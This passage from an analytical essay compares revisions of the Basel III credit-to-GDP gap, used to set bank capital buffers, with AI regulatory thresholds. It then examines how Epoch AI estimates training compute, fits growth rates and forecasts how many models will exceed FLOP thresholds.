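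## What bank capital rules show about real-time trends

Central banks consult the output gap, but no rule requires them to act in a particular way when it reaches a certain value. Bank regulation offers a closer precedent for AI thresholds. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank regulators, added a countercyclical capital buffer to Basel III. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly shareholders' money, that absorbs losses. The buffer requires banks to build up extra capital while credit is booming, so they can use it when borrowers start to default.

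Regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap, or credit gap, to judge whether credit is booming. It is the debt of households and non-financial companies as a percentage of GDP, minus the trend in that percentage. The trend comes from the one-sided Hodrick-Prescott filter with λ set to 400,000, so every trend value regulators use is an end-point estimate.

### From the gap to the buffer

The Basel guide turns the gap into a capital requirement. It states the requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a bank's riskier loans count for more. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, give the end points of the scale: the guide is zero while the gap is below 2 percentage points, and 2.5 percent once the gap is above 10. In between, it rises in a straight line:

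guide = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8.

Each point of gap therefore adds 0.3125 points to the capital guide, so an error of 4 points in the gap moves the guide by up to 1.25 points, half of its full range. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $12.5 billion of capital. The effect depends on the true gap. If the true gap is 5 and the regulator measures 9, the guide rises from 0.9 to 2.2 percent. The same error has no effect if the true gap is −3, where the guide stays at zero, or 12, where it stays at 2.5 percent.

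Lof and Jylhä note that the European version rises in steps of 0.625 points. Many small errors therefore have no effect, but even a small error that crosses a boundary shifts the result by a full step.

### Revisions to the credit gap

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, asked how large such errors are likely to be. They studied American credit data with the method that Orphanides and van Norden had used on the output gap. They ran eleven trend methods on each of 63 vintages of the credit-to-GDP ratio, from 1995 to 2010. The gap changed a great deal even though the vintages look much alike. Almost all of the change came from the trend's end point rather than from corrections to the data, as Orphanides and van Norden had found for output.

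Because data corrections mattered little, Edge and Meisenzahl could use the latest vintage to study a longer period, 1980 to 2010. For each quarter, they compared the gap estimated from data up to that quarter with the gap estimated from the whole series. The table gives their results for five of the methods. The second column divides the standard deviation of the revisions by that of the final gap, so a value of 1 means the revisions vary as much as the final gap.

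| Trend method | Revisions relative to gap | Correlation of first and final gap | Quarters with opposite signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.26 | 0.97 | 11% |
| Cubic curve | 1.11 | 0.37 | 39% |
| Three joined cubic curves | 1.50 | −0.11 | 66% |
| Hodrick-Prescott, λ = 1,600 | 1.19 | 0.41 | 38% |
| Hodrick-Prescott, λ = 400,000 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 27% |

Edge and Meisenzahl say the revisions were about as large as the gap. That is fair for most of the methods, though revisions under the Basel setting in the last row were somewhat smaller relative to the gap. Its typical (root-mean-square) revision was still 5.4 percentage points, enough to move the guide by up to 1.7 points, and its first estimate was too high by 2.6 points on average.

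The straight line has by far the smallest revisions, but Edge and Meisenzahl don't recommend it. Their tests indicate that the trend in American credit changes unpredictably, so a fixed line would produce cycles that aren't there. Small revisions show that a method is stable, but a stable method can still be wrong. For example, a line drawn in 1980 and never updated would have no revisions, however poorly it fit later data.

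The flexible curves did worst because they bend to fit the most recent data. When American credit rose and then fell back between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, the cubic curve at first included part of the rise in the trend, but later estimates removed it.

Waiting a year would not have helped much. With the Basel setting, first-year revisions had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 4.7 for the full revision, so most of the change came later. Banks get a year to build up the buffer, and at the end of that year the regulator would have had little new reason to doubt the original decision, even when it later turned out to be wrong.

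Most of the mistakes would have been false alarms. Suppose regulators had activated the buffer whenever the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. With the Basel setting, they would have activated it in 91 percent of the quarters in which the final gap was in its own top tenth. But the final gap was that high in only 40 percent of the quarters in which they would have activated it.

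Edge and Meisenzahl estimated how two of these false alarms, in the last quarter of 2001 and the second quarter of 2003, would have affected lending. They calculated how far each bank's actual capital would have fallen short of the higher requirement, then multiplied the shortfall by published estimates of how much lending banks cut for each missing dollar. A requirement of 2 extra percentage points in late 2001 would have left banks $24.4 billion short. Lending would have fallen by $45 billion if banks cut $1.86 per dollar, and by $141 billion if they reacted more strongly to a regulatory shortfall and also built up a safety margin of their own. The 2001 recession had just reached its lowest point, and at the upper figure, bank lending in 2002 would have contracted instead of staying flat. Interest rates on loans would hardly have changed. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated only the harm from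 false alarms and didn't compare it with the benefits of having more capital in a real crisis.

Quast (2022), in *Basel III Credit-to-GDP Gaps and the Origins of Their Unreliability*, extended the analysis to 43 countries and looked at every estimate between the first and the last. An estimate that changes and then returns to its starting value looks very reliable if only the first and last figures are compared. For example, the British gap for the end of 1995 was first estimated at about −4 points, but the estimate later rose to about 1 and over two decades returned to about −4.

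Across the 43 countries, later estimates reversed the sign of the first estimate 37 percent of the time on average, and between 23 and 51 percent of the time in individual countries. Later estimates would have implied a different buffer in 39 percent of periods, and the average change was 0.73 percent of risk-weighted assets, or 29 percent of the maximum buffer. In Belgium, one of the worst cases, the guide would have indicated extra capital in real time from the mid-1990s to 2005, but later estimates put credit well below trend in those years. Estimates of the American gap for late 2006 were more consistent, ranging from about 6 to 12 points. All of them implied a buffer on the eve of the crisis, but its size would have ranged from half the maximum to the full maximum.

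Quast's simulations suggest why the estimates keep changing. With λ at 400,000, the trend is nearly a straight line, and each new quarter of data tilts the whole line, which changes the estimates for past quarters too. If the data scatter around a straight line, the tilting soon stops and revisions level off at about 16 percent of a typical gap. If the data follow a random walk, revisions reach 52 percent of a typical gap after three years and 88 percent by the end of the simulation. The country data look more like the random walk, or worse, with an average revision of 38 percent of a typical gap after one year and 98 percent after three.

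However, much of this revision comes too late to affect the original decision. Quast finds that revisions within the first three years give a reason to change the buffer in only 4 percent of periods. By the time most of the larger revisions arrive, a regulator would have reset the buffer several times. These later revisions still damage the historical record, which regulators need to compare today's gap with earlier ones, and perhaps the regulators' credibility with the banks.

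Quast proposes replacing the gap with the change in the credit ratio over two years. This number changes later only if someone corrects the underlying figures. The average change isn't zero, so Quast also subtracts the mean of past changes. This brings back some revision, but signs then reverse only 14 percent of the time. The stability follows from the definition and isn't evidence that the measure finds dangerous booms, which Quast didn't set out to optimise it for.

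### Old data in a new regime

Values from up to ten years ago still have a noticeable weight in the Basel trend. Karagedikli and Rummel traced the effects through several financial crises. In Indonesia, credit rose from 66 percent of GDP in mid-1997 to 129.5 percent a year later, largely because the currency collapsed, then fell to 36 percent over the next year. The spike kept the trend high for about twelve years, and the credit ratio didn't rise above it again until mid-2010. In Malaysia, the credit ratio stopped growing after the 1997 crisis, but the estimated trend kept rising for about five years.

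In both countries, the trend was too high, so the gap was too low. A new credit boom could have been well under way before the guide rose above zero. A trend that includes an exceptional period can therefore cause false reassurance for years afterwards, as well as the false alarms that Edge and Meisenzahl found.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reach a similar conclusion about breaks in the data. In their simulations, a one-time jump of 10 points in the credit ratio affects the gap for more than 20 years. The Japanese series had a jump of about this size in 1998, when statisticians changed how they compiled it. An analyst who knows about such a change can easily correct for it, but the Indonesian spike is harder to correct because it was real and not a result of how the data were compiled.

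Lof and Jylhä's random-walk calculations suggested that the one-sided gap resembles a four-year change, and they checked this on actual data for 43 countries and the euro area. They compared the Basel gap with the plain change in the credit ratio over the best-fitting interval for each country, which was usually close to 16 quarters. The correlation averaged 92 percent and was lowest in Belgium, at 82 percent. In practice, a regulator who reports that credit is 6 points above its long-term trend is reporting something very close to how much the ratio has risen in four years.

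### The gap as a warning

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, accept that the end-point problem exists. But they argue that, because the buffer is meant to have capital in place before a banking crisis, the gap should be judged by whether it rises early enough before crises and stays low otherwise, rather than by whether it agrees with a later estimate.

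They tested six indicators on 26 countries between 1980 and 2012: the credit gap, the growth of credit, GDP and house prices, the share of income that goes to servicing debt, and banks' reliance on less stable funding. Lowering an indicator's threshold catches more crises but also causes more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that the indicator is higher in a randomly chosen quarter before a crisis than in a randomly chosen quarter that no crisis followed. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The credit gap had the highest AUC from five years to two years before a crisis, which is when regulators need to act. The debt service share did better than the credit gap closer to the crisis.

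To find out what regulators would gain from having later data, they then calculated the two-sided gap, which uses such data, and measured its AUC in the same way. It beat the one-sided gap only at horizons of less than a year. The one-sided gap gave better warning at the horizons that matter for the buffer, although it is supposed to be the worse estimate.

*The credit-to-GDP gap and complementary indicators for macroprudential policy*, by Giese, Andersen and colleagues, helps explain this odd result. The one-sided trend lags behind the data, so a gap opens quickly when credit takes off. The two-sided trend also uses data from the coming boom, so it starts to rise earlier and the gap stays small for longer. In Britain, the one-sided gap rose sooner in the booms of the late 1980s and the mid-2000s. It also gave advance signals of all three episodes of British banking distress since the 1960s: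 the secondary banking crisis of 1973, the small banks' crisis of 1990 and the crisis of 2007.

British data corrections behaved differently from American ones. Giese and colleagues found large corrections to the credit ratio in vintages from late 2004 onwards, but smaller changes in the gap between the ratio and its trend. The corrections tended to move neighbouring quarters in the same direction, so the trend moved too and offset part of the change in the ratio. A correction to a single quarter would not be offset in this way.

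The defence has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. Most countries have had at most two banking crises in the data, so a country can't reliably test the gap on its own history. For emerging economies, the gap was only marginally better than a coin toss at predicting crises more than three years ahead. A long boom also raises the trend until the gap closes. In the Netherlands, the gap signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the banking crisis came in 2008. Quast also objects that the method's designers partly fitted it to past American crises, which makes its success there less impressive.

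The AUC also doesn't test everything regulators use the indicator for. It depends only on the order of the values, so doubling every estimate would leave the AUC unchanged but make the buffer guide very different. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis give good evidence that the credit gap ranks dangerous periods above safe ones. This supports using the gap to decide when to look more closely, but is weaker support for a formula that sets the size of the requirement.

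The formula is less sensitive to some errors because the buffer stays constant when the gap is below 2 points or above 10. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis simulated 100 credit series and compared the gap calculated from all the data with the gap calculated without the first five years. After ten years, the median difference was less than half a point, but differences reached 4 points even within the middle half of the simulations. In actual data, such differences could take 20 years to disappear. Yet after ten years both gaps gave the same buffer in most cases, because they were often both below 2 or both above 10. Following an earlier rule of thumb, they advise against using the gap until a country has at least ten years of data.

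### The dispute with Hamilton

Hamilton's case against the Hodrick-Prescott filter directly challenged the Basel rule. Hamilton objected to the unstable end point and the choice of λ, and also argued that the filter creates patterns that aren't in the data. Drehmann and Yetman defended the credit gap in *Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* (2018) and followed up with *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (2021). They again tested whether the gap predicts crises. According to Alessandri, Bologna and Galardo's *Financial crises, macroprudential policy and the reliability of credit-to-GDP gaps* (2021), Drehmann and Yetman found that Hamilton's method performs poorly on credit ratios and that other filters don't easily beat the Basel gap.

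The two sides are largely answering different questions. Hamilton asks whether the filter separates a real trend from a real cycle, while Drehmann and Yetman ask whether the resulting gap helps predict crises. A filter can fail Hamilton's test and still produce a gap that tends to be high before crises, so his objections don't show that the gap is useless as a warning. That predictive evidence still doesn't establish that the trend is the true long-run path of credit.

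Lof and Jylhä find that on data resembling a random walk, both methods come close to measuring the change since an earlier date. This narrows the disagreement further, because choosing between the methods is then mostly a choice of how far back to look. Hamilton usually looks back two years but, as Quast notes, suggests five for debt cycles. A slow credit boom would show up better in a four-year change than in a two-year one.

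### Predicting the revision

Alessandri and colleagues tried to repair the Basel filter rather than replace it. Their European Systemic Risk Board working paper covers 26 countries from 1971 to 2018. They found that the one-sided gap overshoots. When the gap is high, later revisions tend to lower it, with an average correlation of −0.49 between the gap and its revision. The errors also persist from one quarter to the next, which makes them partly predictable, so a regulator can correct for them in advance.

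To correct the current gap, the regulator calculates the one-sided and two-sided gaps for every past quarter and subtracts the first from the second. It then discards the most recent differences, which shrink to zero whatever the true error is because the two filters always agree at the end of the data. It uses a simple regression on the earlier differences and gaps to predict the current error, and adds the prediction to the current gap. If the gap is 8 points and the predicted error is −3, the corrected gap is 5. The predictions were most accurate when they used differences at least six quarters old.

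One year before a crisis, the corrected gap had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary one-sided gap and 0.86 for the two-sided gap. When Alessandri and colleagues issued a warning at a 30 percent estimated chance of crisis, the corrected gap identified 29 percent more crisis quarters than the uncorrected one, with slightly fewer false alarms. The advantage was smaller two years ahead. The corrections used data up to 2018, so the exercise doesn't fully reproduce what a regulator would have known at the time.

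These results seem to contradict Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, who found that hindsight doesn't improve the warning. The horizon probably accounts for part of the difference. They did find an advantage for the two-sided gap at horizons of less than four quarters, and Alessandri and colleagues' main test is at exactly four. The two-sided gap also uses data from after the crisis it is meant to predict. Credit often falls then, which lowers the estimated trend and makes the preceding boom stand out.

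Correcting the gap also makes the buffer more sensitive to the errors that remain. Corrected gaps are smaller, so Alessandri and colleagues had to change the guide. Their version raises the buffer from zero to 2.5 percent as the corrected gap goes from 0 to 5 points. A 4-point error can then move the requirement by 2 points instead of 1.25, so the correction has to reduce errors by more than a third before the buffer becomes any steadier.

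### Guided discretion

Under Basel III, regulators calculate the gap and look up the buffer it implies, but they don't have to adopt that buffer. The gap's role is "to inform, rather than dictate", as Drehmann and Tsatsaronis put it. Regulators also consider other evidence, choose the buffer themselves and explain their decision publicly, an arrangement they call guided discretion.

The reasons for having a guide are partly political. Raising capital requirements during a boom is unpopular, and a common formula makes it harder for a regulator to excuse doing nothing, because any departure from it has to be explained. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis think regulators should need strong evidence to depart from it. One false signal in one country isn't enough to show that the gap doesn't work there, because each country has had so few crises.

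Regulators have discretion because the indicator has known faults. The ratio of credit to GDP rises when GDP collapses, even if borrowing hasn't increased, so a mechanical rule could require more capital during a recession. Using average GDP over five years reduces these false signals but lowers the AUC somewhat. A person looking at the figures can see at once whether credit or GDP has moved. By 2014 the Bank of England was using 18 core indicators, including the credit gap, and the Swiss, Norwegian and Indian central banks each followed a few others, mostly related to property markets.

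Discretion doesn't remove the risk of a false alarm. Edge and Meisenzahl point out that officials in late 2001, faced with a high real-time gap, might have thought it prudent to raise the buffer despite the recession. Their decision would have rested partly on a faulty estimate. Discretion helps most when the other indicators have different sources of error, because several gaps calculated with the same filter would tend to be wrong at the same time.

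### Where the comparison with AI holds

Accurate data don't make an end-point estimate reliable, and this is the finding that applies most directly to AI. American credit statistics had few important corrections, and Edge and Meisenzahl had 26 years of quarterly figures before their first estimate, yet the revisions were still nearly as large as the gap. AI analysts have much less data. Anthropic's baseline trend rests on eight models released at irregular intervals, while the shortest credit series that meets the ten-year rule has 40 evenly spaced values. A correction to one model's score also doesn't cancel out as the British corrections did.

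Alessandri and colleagues' correction would be hard to apply to a capability index because it needs a long record of past errors to predict the next one. An index with a handful of frontier models, refitted whenever a new model arrives, doesn't yet have such a record.

The main defence of the credit gap is also unavailable for AI thresholds. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis could set revisions aside because they had something better to test the gap against, crises in many countries over three decades. Alessandri and colleagues had 37 crises. There is no comparable list of AI disasters that followed unusually rapid progress, and there is only one global frontier instead of dozens of national histories. Calculating an AUC for a slope ratio requires both cases in which the danger materialised and cases in which it didn't.

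This defence would not work for some AI rules even if the record existed. The credit gap is used to indicate the risk of a banking crisis, so it can be a poor measure of trend and still a good warning. A threshold such as Anthropic's, which depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled, is about the trend itself. If later data show that the pace hadn't doubled, the company's earlier conclusion was wrong, however sensible its precautions were. A rule that used the same ratio only to prompt a closer investigation would be more like the Basel buffer, but for now whoever set the trigger would not know how often it would miss a real danger.

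## How counting choices change the training compute trend

Unlike credit and GDP, training compute has no official statistics, and many leading AI developers keep their figures secret. Most published growth rates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose public database covers more than 3,500 models. Many of the database's compute figures are estimates. Epoch AI's figures for recent growth range from 3.3 to 9.5 times a year, depending on which models it counts and how it fits the trend line.

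### Estimating one training run

When a developer publishes a model's training compute, the database records that number. For other models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods.

The preferred way to estimate training compute is to count operations. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. A parameter is an adjustable number inside the model, and a token is a fragment of text. Two of the six operations produce the model's prediction, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP).

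An analyst who knows the hardware can instead estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI disclosed that training its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. If the chips averaged 30 percent of their top speed of 125 trillion operations per second, the training run used about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent, and assuming 50 percent instead of 30 would raise the estimate by two thirds.

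If a developer discloses neither a model's size nor its hardware, benchmark scores can give a rough estimate of its training compute. The analyst fits a curve linking compute to scores for models with known compute, then uses it to estimate the undisclosed figure from the model's scores. Epoch AI tested this on models whose true compute it knew and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method also overestimates compute for newer models, because better algorithms reach the same score with less compute, so Epoch AI did not apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering.

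The database labels each record by its uncertainty. With 90 percent confidence, the true value lies within a factor of 3 of a "confident" figure, 10 of a "likely" one and about 30 of a "speculative" one. An uncertain figure can also affect the estimates for other models. Inflection, an American developer, said its Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI never published GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI instead listed Inflection-2.5 at 1.0 × 10^25, because it outperformed an earlier Inflection model reported to have used that much compute.

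The methods can produce very different estimates. The same list has OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs up to about 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format. The low ends of both ranges, with the chips running at 30 percent of top speed, give 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The high ends, at 50 percent, give 7.1 × 10^26. If the hardware estimate is right, the listed figure is too low by a factor of 1.4 to 11, and GPT-4.5 may well have exceeded the American threshold of 10^26.

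### Fitting the growth rate

Epoch AI estimates growth by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. It then draws many random samples from its list of models, with repeats allowed, and fits a line to each. The published interval covers most of the resulting slopes.

This interval reflects how much the slope depends on which models are in the dataset, but not the errors that many recent estimates share. For example, in a dataset of 42 models, spaced eight to a year, compute might grow 4.8 times a year. If the newest estimate is three times too low, correcting it raises the growth rate only to 4.9. If the newest eight are all three times too low, perhaps because developers have stopped disclosing the same detail, correcting them raises the rate to 5.8, which is above the top of the 90 percent interval Epoch AI published for a dataset of this size.

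The table gives growth rates from the institute's May 2024 analysis, followed by two later estimates for the five largest language models. "Largest" means a model ranked in the top five or ten by size when it was released.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Months for a tenfold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 20 |
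| All notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 (1.5–11.8) | 19 |
| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 17 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 19 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 23 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 12 |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 17 |
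| Five largest language models | 2020 to 2025 | 4.8 (4.1–5.6) | 18 |
| Five largest language models | 2020 to 2026 | 5 (4–6) | 17 |

The 2025 estimate is from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The latest figure, 5x a year, is from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated November 5, 2026. Epoch AI gives the interval for that figure elsewhere.

The growth rate depends on which models are counted. A model is notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognized benchmark, has over 1,000 citations or has many users. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5 times a year, more than twice as fast as for notable models in general. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field around 2020. After that, compute for the largest language models grew about 5 times a year. A regulator who extrapolated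 the 9.5 rate would have assumed that temporary catch-up growth was permanent.

The exact number of models counted as large matters much less. Any cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gives growth of between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year since 2010. But the institute's 2022 definition, which counts a model as large-scale if it is well above the average of its time, gives only 3.7 times a year on the same data. The two definitions sound almost alike, but training compute takes 21 months to grow tenfold under the older one and 17 months under the newer.

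The trend also depends on whether one counts the largest models or the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That implies growth of less than 1.6 times a year, compared with 5 times a year for the largest runs. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their smaller competitors.

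Shortening the period from fourteen years to the last 27 months barely changes the estimated growth rate for notable models, but it widens the interval so much that it includes both near-stagnation and a tenfold rise every year. For the largest models, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a slowdown around 2018. The size of that slowdown depends heavily on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from 2017 that used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

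The growth estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted line. With the AlphaGo models included, estimated recent growth is 3.3 times a year if the line may only bend (a change in pace), but 4.4 if it may also jump (a shift in level). That shortens the time to a tenfold rise from 23 months to 19. When the institute let the line for all notable models bend, the recent growth rate was 5.6 times a year, with an upper bound above 100,000. The procedure required only ten models on each side of the breakpoint, so in some samples the "recent trend" covered just a few months.

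A similar choice would have mattered to anyone setting a threshold in mid-2020, when GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, was the largest model of the decade so far. Using only models released before then, Epoch AI calculates that compute grew 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 times a year for the largest ten. Starting from GPT-3, growth at the slower rate would reach 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, and growth at the faster rate in mid-2023. The first model known to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The broader sample therefore gave the better forecast, although the narrower one seems more relevant to a rule about frontier models. This comparison is quasi-real in Orphanides and van Norden's sense, because it uses the 2024 database, which contains corrections and additions unavailable in 2020.

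### Dates and stages of training

Epoch AI dates a model by its publication. A constant delay between the start of training and publication would not affect the growth rate, but Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. At that rate, a typical frontier run grew from about 19 days in early 2020 to 100 days in early 2025. Dating models by the start of training shortens the five years between two such models by 81 days, which raises the estimated growth in training compute from 4.8 to about 5.2 times a year.

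For a rule, the choice of date matters most for the newest models. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a model released six months after training used less than half the compute of the largest run finishing at the time of its release. Some announced models may also never be released. Epoch AI listed Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while Meta was still training it.

It is becoming harder to say what counts as training. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Since late 2024, developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI reports that compute for this reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months,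 far faster than pre-training compute. If a developer uses 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning, then 400 on each a year later, pre-training compute has grown fourfold but the total has grown almost eightfold. The extra growth is real but can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, it can grow no faster than the budget does.

Epoch AI's database adds the compute used for pre-training and later training without weighting them. It leaves out the compute developers use to generate synthetic training data, which the EU AI Act counts but President Biden's executive order did not. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained with unusually heavy use of synthetic data, and generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. A model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training and the same proportion of compute for synthetic data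 would be above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI would list it below.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", is hard to classify because the teacher's training may have used many times the student's compute, and one teacher can have several students. Counting the teacher's compute for each student repeats the same computation in the data, while counting only the student's can make a very capable model look small. A count of the final training run also leaves out failed runs and experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but more for GPT-5's development as a whole. Compute would therefore fall between the two models in a series that counts only final runs, and rise in one that counts all development.

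### Revisions and the newest months

The long-run trend has been fairly stable across versions of the database. In 2022 the institute had compute estimates for 98 notable models and put growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year. By May 2024 it had 333 estimates and put growth at 4.1. Estimates of recent frontier growth changed much more. The 2022 analysis found growth of 2.3 times a year among large-scale models from 2016 to 2022, or 33 months for a tenfold rise. The 2024 analysis, with a new definition and more data, gave a preferred estimate of 4.2 times a year for the period after 2018. Someone who used the lower rate to set a three-year review schedule would have expected frontier compute to grow 12-fold between reviews, rather than the 74-fold implied by the higher rate.

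Definitions can also change with little notice. In January 2025, Epoch AI's database page defined frontier models as those among the five largest at release, but the current page says ten. Epoch AI's *Changelog* mentions a clarification of the criterion in May 2025. The growth rate is nearly the same under both definitions, but a law that used the newer one would cover a different set of companies.

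Counts of recent models are especially subject to revision. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that the annual number of notable models with compute estimates appeared to fall after 2021. In a copy of the database from a year before, the fall began even earlier. Its start moved later as the institute added older models, so at least part of the decline was due to reporting lag. Major models usually enter the database within two weeks of release, but a paper can take years to reach the 1,000 citations that can qualify its model as notable. In 2023, only 44 of 70 notable new models had a compute estimate.

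For the largest models, the main problem is secrecy. When the compute of a very large model is unknown, a smaller model takes its place among the top five, which pulls down the newest end of the trend. Benchmark-based estimates have the opposite bias, since algorithmic progress makes new models look as if they used more compute than they did. Analysts can't assume these errors cancel out.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run should have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth slowed sharply, or developers trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. Undisclosed training probably explains at least part of the gap, given how far capabilities advanced in 2026, but the compute data aren't enough to confirm this. The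 estimate of fivefold annual growth since 2020 is weak evidence about the past year because it is based mostly on older models and would hardly change if recent growth had slowed.

### From a growth rate to a forecast

A seemingly narrow interval of 4.1 to 5.6 times a year produces widely different projections because growth compounds. A tenfold rise takes about 20 months at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. After three years, compute has grown 69-fold or 176-fold, so the projected frontiers differ by a factor of 2.5. Starting from Grok 4, the projections for mid-2028 are 3.4 × 10^28 and 8.8 × 10^28 FLOP. With the 2026 interval of 4 to 6 times a year, the projections differ by a factor of 3.4 after three years.

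These ranges describe uncertainty about past growth, but a forecast also has to assume that growth continues. About a third of the increase in compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that if a run would take more than about nine months, developers would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. It expects frontier runs to reach this limit around 2027, with an interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, compute would grow about 3.4 times a year instead of 4.8. Over three years that is a 40-fold increase, well below the lower end of the projected range. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, so the old trend may continue.

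### Forecasting how many models a threshold covers

A regulator with a fixed threshold needs to know how many models will exceed it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Incomplete disclosure alone therefore left the count anywhere from 33 to 55.

In April 2025, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning published a forecast of how many models would exceed training compute thresholds through 2028. Their main inputs were Epoch AI's data on notable models from 2017 to 2023, the total compute used for training each year, and how that compute is divided among models of different sizes. They used these to simulate the training compute of future releases, then counted the models above each threshold. Their 90 percent intervals for the end of 2028 were 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP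 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

Epoch AI published its own forecast a month later, based on investment, chip prices, training time and the historical spread of model sizes. Its median was 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. At the end of 2028, the median is near the top of Kumar and Manning's range. Epoch's conservative and aggressive scenarios gave 61 and 528 models by 2030.

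Part of that spread comes from how the institute interpreted the recent fall in model numbers. The median scenario assumes that the number of new notable models with compute estimates grows 18 percent a year, reaching 162 in 2030. The aggressive scenario treats the whole fall since 2021 as a reporting lag and reaches 310. The conservative scenario assumes that the number rises by three or four each year, reaching 68. This linear trend fits the data since 2010 better than exponential growth does, but exponential growth fits better if the data start in 2000, so the choice of starting year can more than double the forecast.

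So far, Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 looks plausible, and its lower end may prove too low. Reaching that lower end, 103 models by the end of 2028, would take 20 more models a year from the 33 counted in mid-2025. The count had already grown by about 14 a year since GPT-4, and the wave of new models that Bertuzzi expected in 2026 would speed this up. The forecasts for 10^26 are much harder to check. The mid-2025 list put two models above that level, Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 followed in July. It is unclear whether the total had reached 10 by the start of 2026, because developers disclosed very little about the models that would determine the count.

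### What happens when the cut-off follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a frontier-connected threshold would cover, meaning models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was steady at 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. Using the same cut-off, Epoch AI found a historical median of only 3 notable models a year and projected 11 a year by 2030 in its median scenario. In both forecasts, the number of covered models grows slowly, which makes this kind of rule attractive to an agency with a fixed staff.

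The mid-2025 list roughly supports them. Five models announced in the first half of 2025, including Grok-3, had estimated training compute within a factor of ten of Grok-3's. Another five had no numerical estimate but may have been large enough. Five to ten models in half a year is a rate of 10 to 20 a year.

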